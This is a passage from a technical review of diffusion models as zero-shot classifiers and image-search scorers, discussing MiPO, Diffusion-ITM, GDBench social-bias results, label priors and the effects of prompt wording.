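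### Does a high error mean a rare image?

MiPO's reward is the denoising error under the picture's own caption, the same error a diffusion classifier uses to reject labels. At the high noise level MiPO uses, the model's estimate is close to a typical picture for the caption, so the reward measures how far a picture is from typical. If the caption describes a duck, an unusual but correct duck earns a high reward, but so might a duck with two beaks or a picture with no duck.

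As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the original's. The penalty limits the damage, but it doesn't distinguish good rare pictures from bad ones, because the original model seldom produces either. The table shows the results for the two groups of CIFAR-10 images.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Minority images | Majority images |
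|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| MiPO without the penalty | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| MiPO with the penalty, all generation steps | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| MiPO with the penalty, first 40% of steps | 81.7% | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came without the penalty, which added two points for minority images and about half a point for majority images. With 1,000 images per group, those additions could be partly due to chance.

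The best evidence for the method is also in the table, where minority images gained more than twice as much as majority images. The density estimate that defined these groups was separate from the reward, and the pattern would be surprising if the reward had mostly favoured botched pictures. A run with the same captions and an unrelated reward would show how much of the gain comes from seeking rare pictures and how much from extra training.

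MiPO seems to have rewarded some worse pictures. After MiPO, an automatic score for how well pictures match their captions fell from 31.8 to 30.8, and the score from HPSv3, which predicts human preference, fell from 5.8 to 4.4. The paper's text calls both changes improvements, but its table shows declines. The score from ImageReward, another preference predictor, rose from 0.18 to 0.23.

A low error may not mean that an image is common, either. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photos of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Simple images seem to get low errors whether or not the training data contained many like them. MiPO's reward may therefore favour busy, detailed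 pictures as much as rare ones.

### When the image's own likelihood matters

A preference for simple images does no direct harm when a classifier labels one image, because every label faces the same image. The log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log p(x | y) = log p(x) + [log p(x | y) − log p(x)]

The first part, log p(x), measures how probable the image is without any caption. The bracket measures how much the caption raises that probability. For a fixed image x, log p(x) is the same for every label y, so it cancels when labels are compared.

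The log p(x) term doesn't cancel in image search, where the task is to find the image that best matches a caption. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x), and p(y) is the same for every candidate because the caption is fixed. The best match is the image with the largest log p(x | y) − log p(x). Ranking images by denoising error alone leaves log p(x) in the score, which favors images that are easy to denoise.

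In this invented example, the caption is "a red kite above a crowded beach".

| Photo | Error without the caption | Error with the caption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded beach with a red kite | 640 | 632 | −8 |
| Empty grey sky | 410 | 411 | +1 |

Choosing the image with the lower error gives the empty sky, because 411 is lower than 632. But the caption lowers the error only on the beach photo, so choosing by the change in error gives the right image.

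Krojer and colleagues built this correction into a method called Diffusion-ITM (ITM for image-text matching). It subtracts the denoiser's error without a caption from its error with one, using the same noise for both. Kong and colleagues derived the same difference as the evidence a caption provides, except for the sign and the timestep weights. The theoretical drawback is that the result is no longer a bound when the denoiser is imperfect, because the two errors enter the difference with opposite signs.

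The correction had a large effect with Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the Flickr30K and ImageCoDe tests, the model picks from ten similar images. In the SVO test, it picks between two images whose descriptions differ in one part of the sentence, here the verb. In Winoground, it must pick the right image for each of two captions.

| Image search task | Guessing | Plain denoising error | Diffusion-ITM | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
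|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | 10% | 11.1% | 61.5% | 79.9% |
| SVO, verbs | 50% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 85.6% |
| ImageCoDe, still photos | 10% | 8.9% | 42.5% | 69.8% |
| ImageCoDe, video frames | 10% | 9.0% | 21.1% | 26.0% |
| Winoground, choosing images | 25% | 0.25% | 10.2% | 11.3% |

The Winoground row fits the derivation especially well. A score that depends almost entirely on the image picks the same image for both captions and fails every example. Plain denoising error got one of the 400 examples right. Diffusion-ITM fixed this failure but still scored below chance, as OpenCLIP did.

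Krojer and colleagues describe Diffusion-ITM as close to CLIP on image search, but it trailed OpenCLIP by 18 points on Flickr30K and 27 on the still photos. The Flickr30K test also put CLIP models at a disadvantage, because its ten candidates were the ones that a CLIP model scored as most alike.

They also tried the reverse correction when choosing between captions, subtracting each caption's error on a plain grey image, which stood in for an average picture. In theory, this could remove an advantage that some captions have on every image, but accuracy dropped significantly. A grey image is probably too unlike a photo to reveal such an advantage.

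These tests are part of GDBench, a set of seven matching tasks and one test of social bias. Krojer and colleagues expected a generative model to get different examples right than the discriminative models CLIP and BLIP. They found no evidence of this on the three datasets they checked, and perhaps signs of the opposite. They suspect that Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder is a large part of the reason.

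### Social bias

GDBench's bias test uses photos that represent religions, nationalities and sexual orientations, along with pleasant words such as "joy" and unpleasant ones such as "corrupt". For each photo, the test measures how much better the pleasant words match than the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference in this measure between two groups of photos, divided by the standard deviation across the photos. A positive effect size means the pleasant words fit the first group better.

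| Groups | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ResNet-50x64 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian, Muslim | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| Hindu, Muslim | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| American, Arab | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Heterosexual, LGBT | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| Average size, all comparisons | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

All four models favour the same groups, and every difference in the first four rows is statistically significant. A diffusion classifier choosing between captions with these words could therefore treat photos of people from different groups differently.

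Stable Diffusion has smaller effects than CLIP, but this doesn't establish that it is less biased. Krojer and colleagues used only 20 noise samples per pair, which leaves random error in Stable Diffusion's scores. This error increases the standard deviation across photos, and the effect size shrinks because it is divided by that standard deviation. CLIP's scores have no such error, so at least some of the difference could come from the noise.

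Krojer and colleagues warn that a small effect doesn't show that a model is fair, though a large one is a sign of bias. Their test leaves out gender, and traits such as religion are often not visible in a photo. Their results also conflict with those of Luccioni and colleagues, who measured bias in generated pictures and found Stable Diffusion 2.0 more biased than 1.4. In GDBench, the later version of Stable Diffusion had the smaller effects.

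### How common is each label?

Label frequency can also cause errors. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) explains that models like CLIP learn the label frequencies of their training data, so their predictions favour concepts that are common on the web. Its method estimates those frequencies from unlabelled images of the new task and corrects for them. A diffusion classifier has an advantage in principle because it scores p(x | y), which does not include the frequency of y. But frequency may still affect its accuracy, because a denoiser that has seen few pictures of a label will probably predict them less well.

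A user who knows the true class frequencies can then replace the uniform prior by adding the logarithms of those frequencies to the log-likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires. But the effect of the prior depends on the scale of the denoising errors, which isn't fixed. In the earlier fox example, "coyote" trailed "red fox" by 2 units. If coyotes were nine times as common as red foxes, the prior would add the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2, to the score for "coyote" relative to "red fox", and "coyote" would win. With mean errors instead of summed ones, the gap would shrink to about 0.0001, and almost any difference in frequency would decide the answer. Finding a sensible scale requires labelled images, which a zero-shot classifier doesn't have.

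### Names and wording

A template such as "a photo of a" adds the same words to every label, so much of its effect on the denoising error should cancel when labels are compared, as the effect of shared noise does. This would explain why Clark and Jaini got accuracies within 1.5 points of each other with four templates on CIFAR-100. The effect of a bad class name doesn't cancel, because the name differs between labels. More noise samples won't help if the name is ambiguous, as "crane" is. CLIP's revised class names, which Clark and Jaini reused, replace it with "crane bird".

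Tests on discriminative models suggest how much the wording of a prompt can affect accuracy. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that revised ImageNet class names beat the original ones from WordNet. Adding the template "itap of" (short for "I took a picture of") to the revised names raised accuracy by almost one point. Choosing the best template for each class raised it to 89.96%, but this used the validation labels, so it is an upper limit. Odd templates sometimes did well on classes with many labelling mistakes. Only 32% of the "polecat" images have the right label, so a better score on that class may not mean better recognition.

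Li and colleagues expect that prompts closer to Stable Diffusion's training captions would improve its accuracy, but they did not test this.

Wording matters much more when the sentence contains the answer. For example, the concept association bias score varied by more than 20 points across the 12 wordings in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. The table shows seven of them, using a red strawberry as the example, with scores from 0 to 100.

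| Wording | Position of the colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| a red strawberry in a complex scene | Before the fruit | 60.5 |
| a red strawberry | Before the fruit | 62.5 |
| a red strawberry and another object (the one chosen) | Before the fruit | 68.0 |
| a red strawberry alongside another object | Before the fruit | 68.5 |
| a strawberry with red coloring in a multi-object scene | After the fruit | 72.5 |
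| in this picture, the color of the strawberry is red | After the fruit | 78.0 |
| a strawberry colored red alongside another object | After the fruit | 82.0 |

The nine wordings that put the colour directly before the fruit all scored 68.5 or less, and the three that put it after the fruit all scored 72.5 or more. Two wordings that differ only in the colour's position scored 13.5 points apart. A plausible reason is that phrases like "a red strawberry" are common in web captions and phrases like "a strawberry colored red" are rare, so the denoiser was trained on fewer examples that link a colour to the noun before it.

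The researchers chose a wording from the middle of the range. They argue that the lowest scores came from phrases such as "in a complex scene", which add unnecessary words to the prompt and weaken the test. But "a red strawberry" has no extra words and also scored lower than their choice, so extra words can't be the whole explanation.
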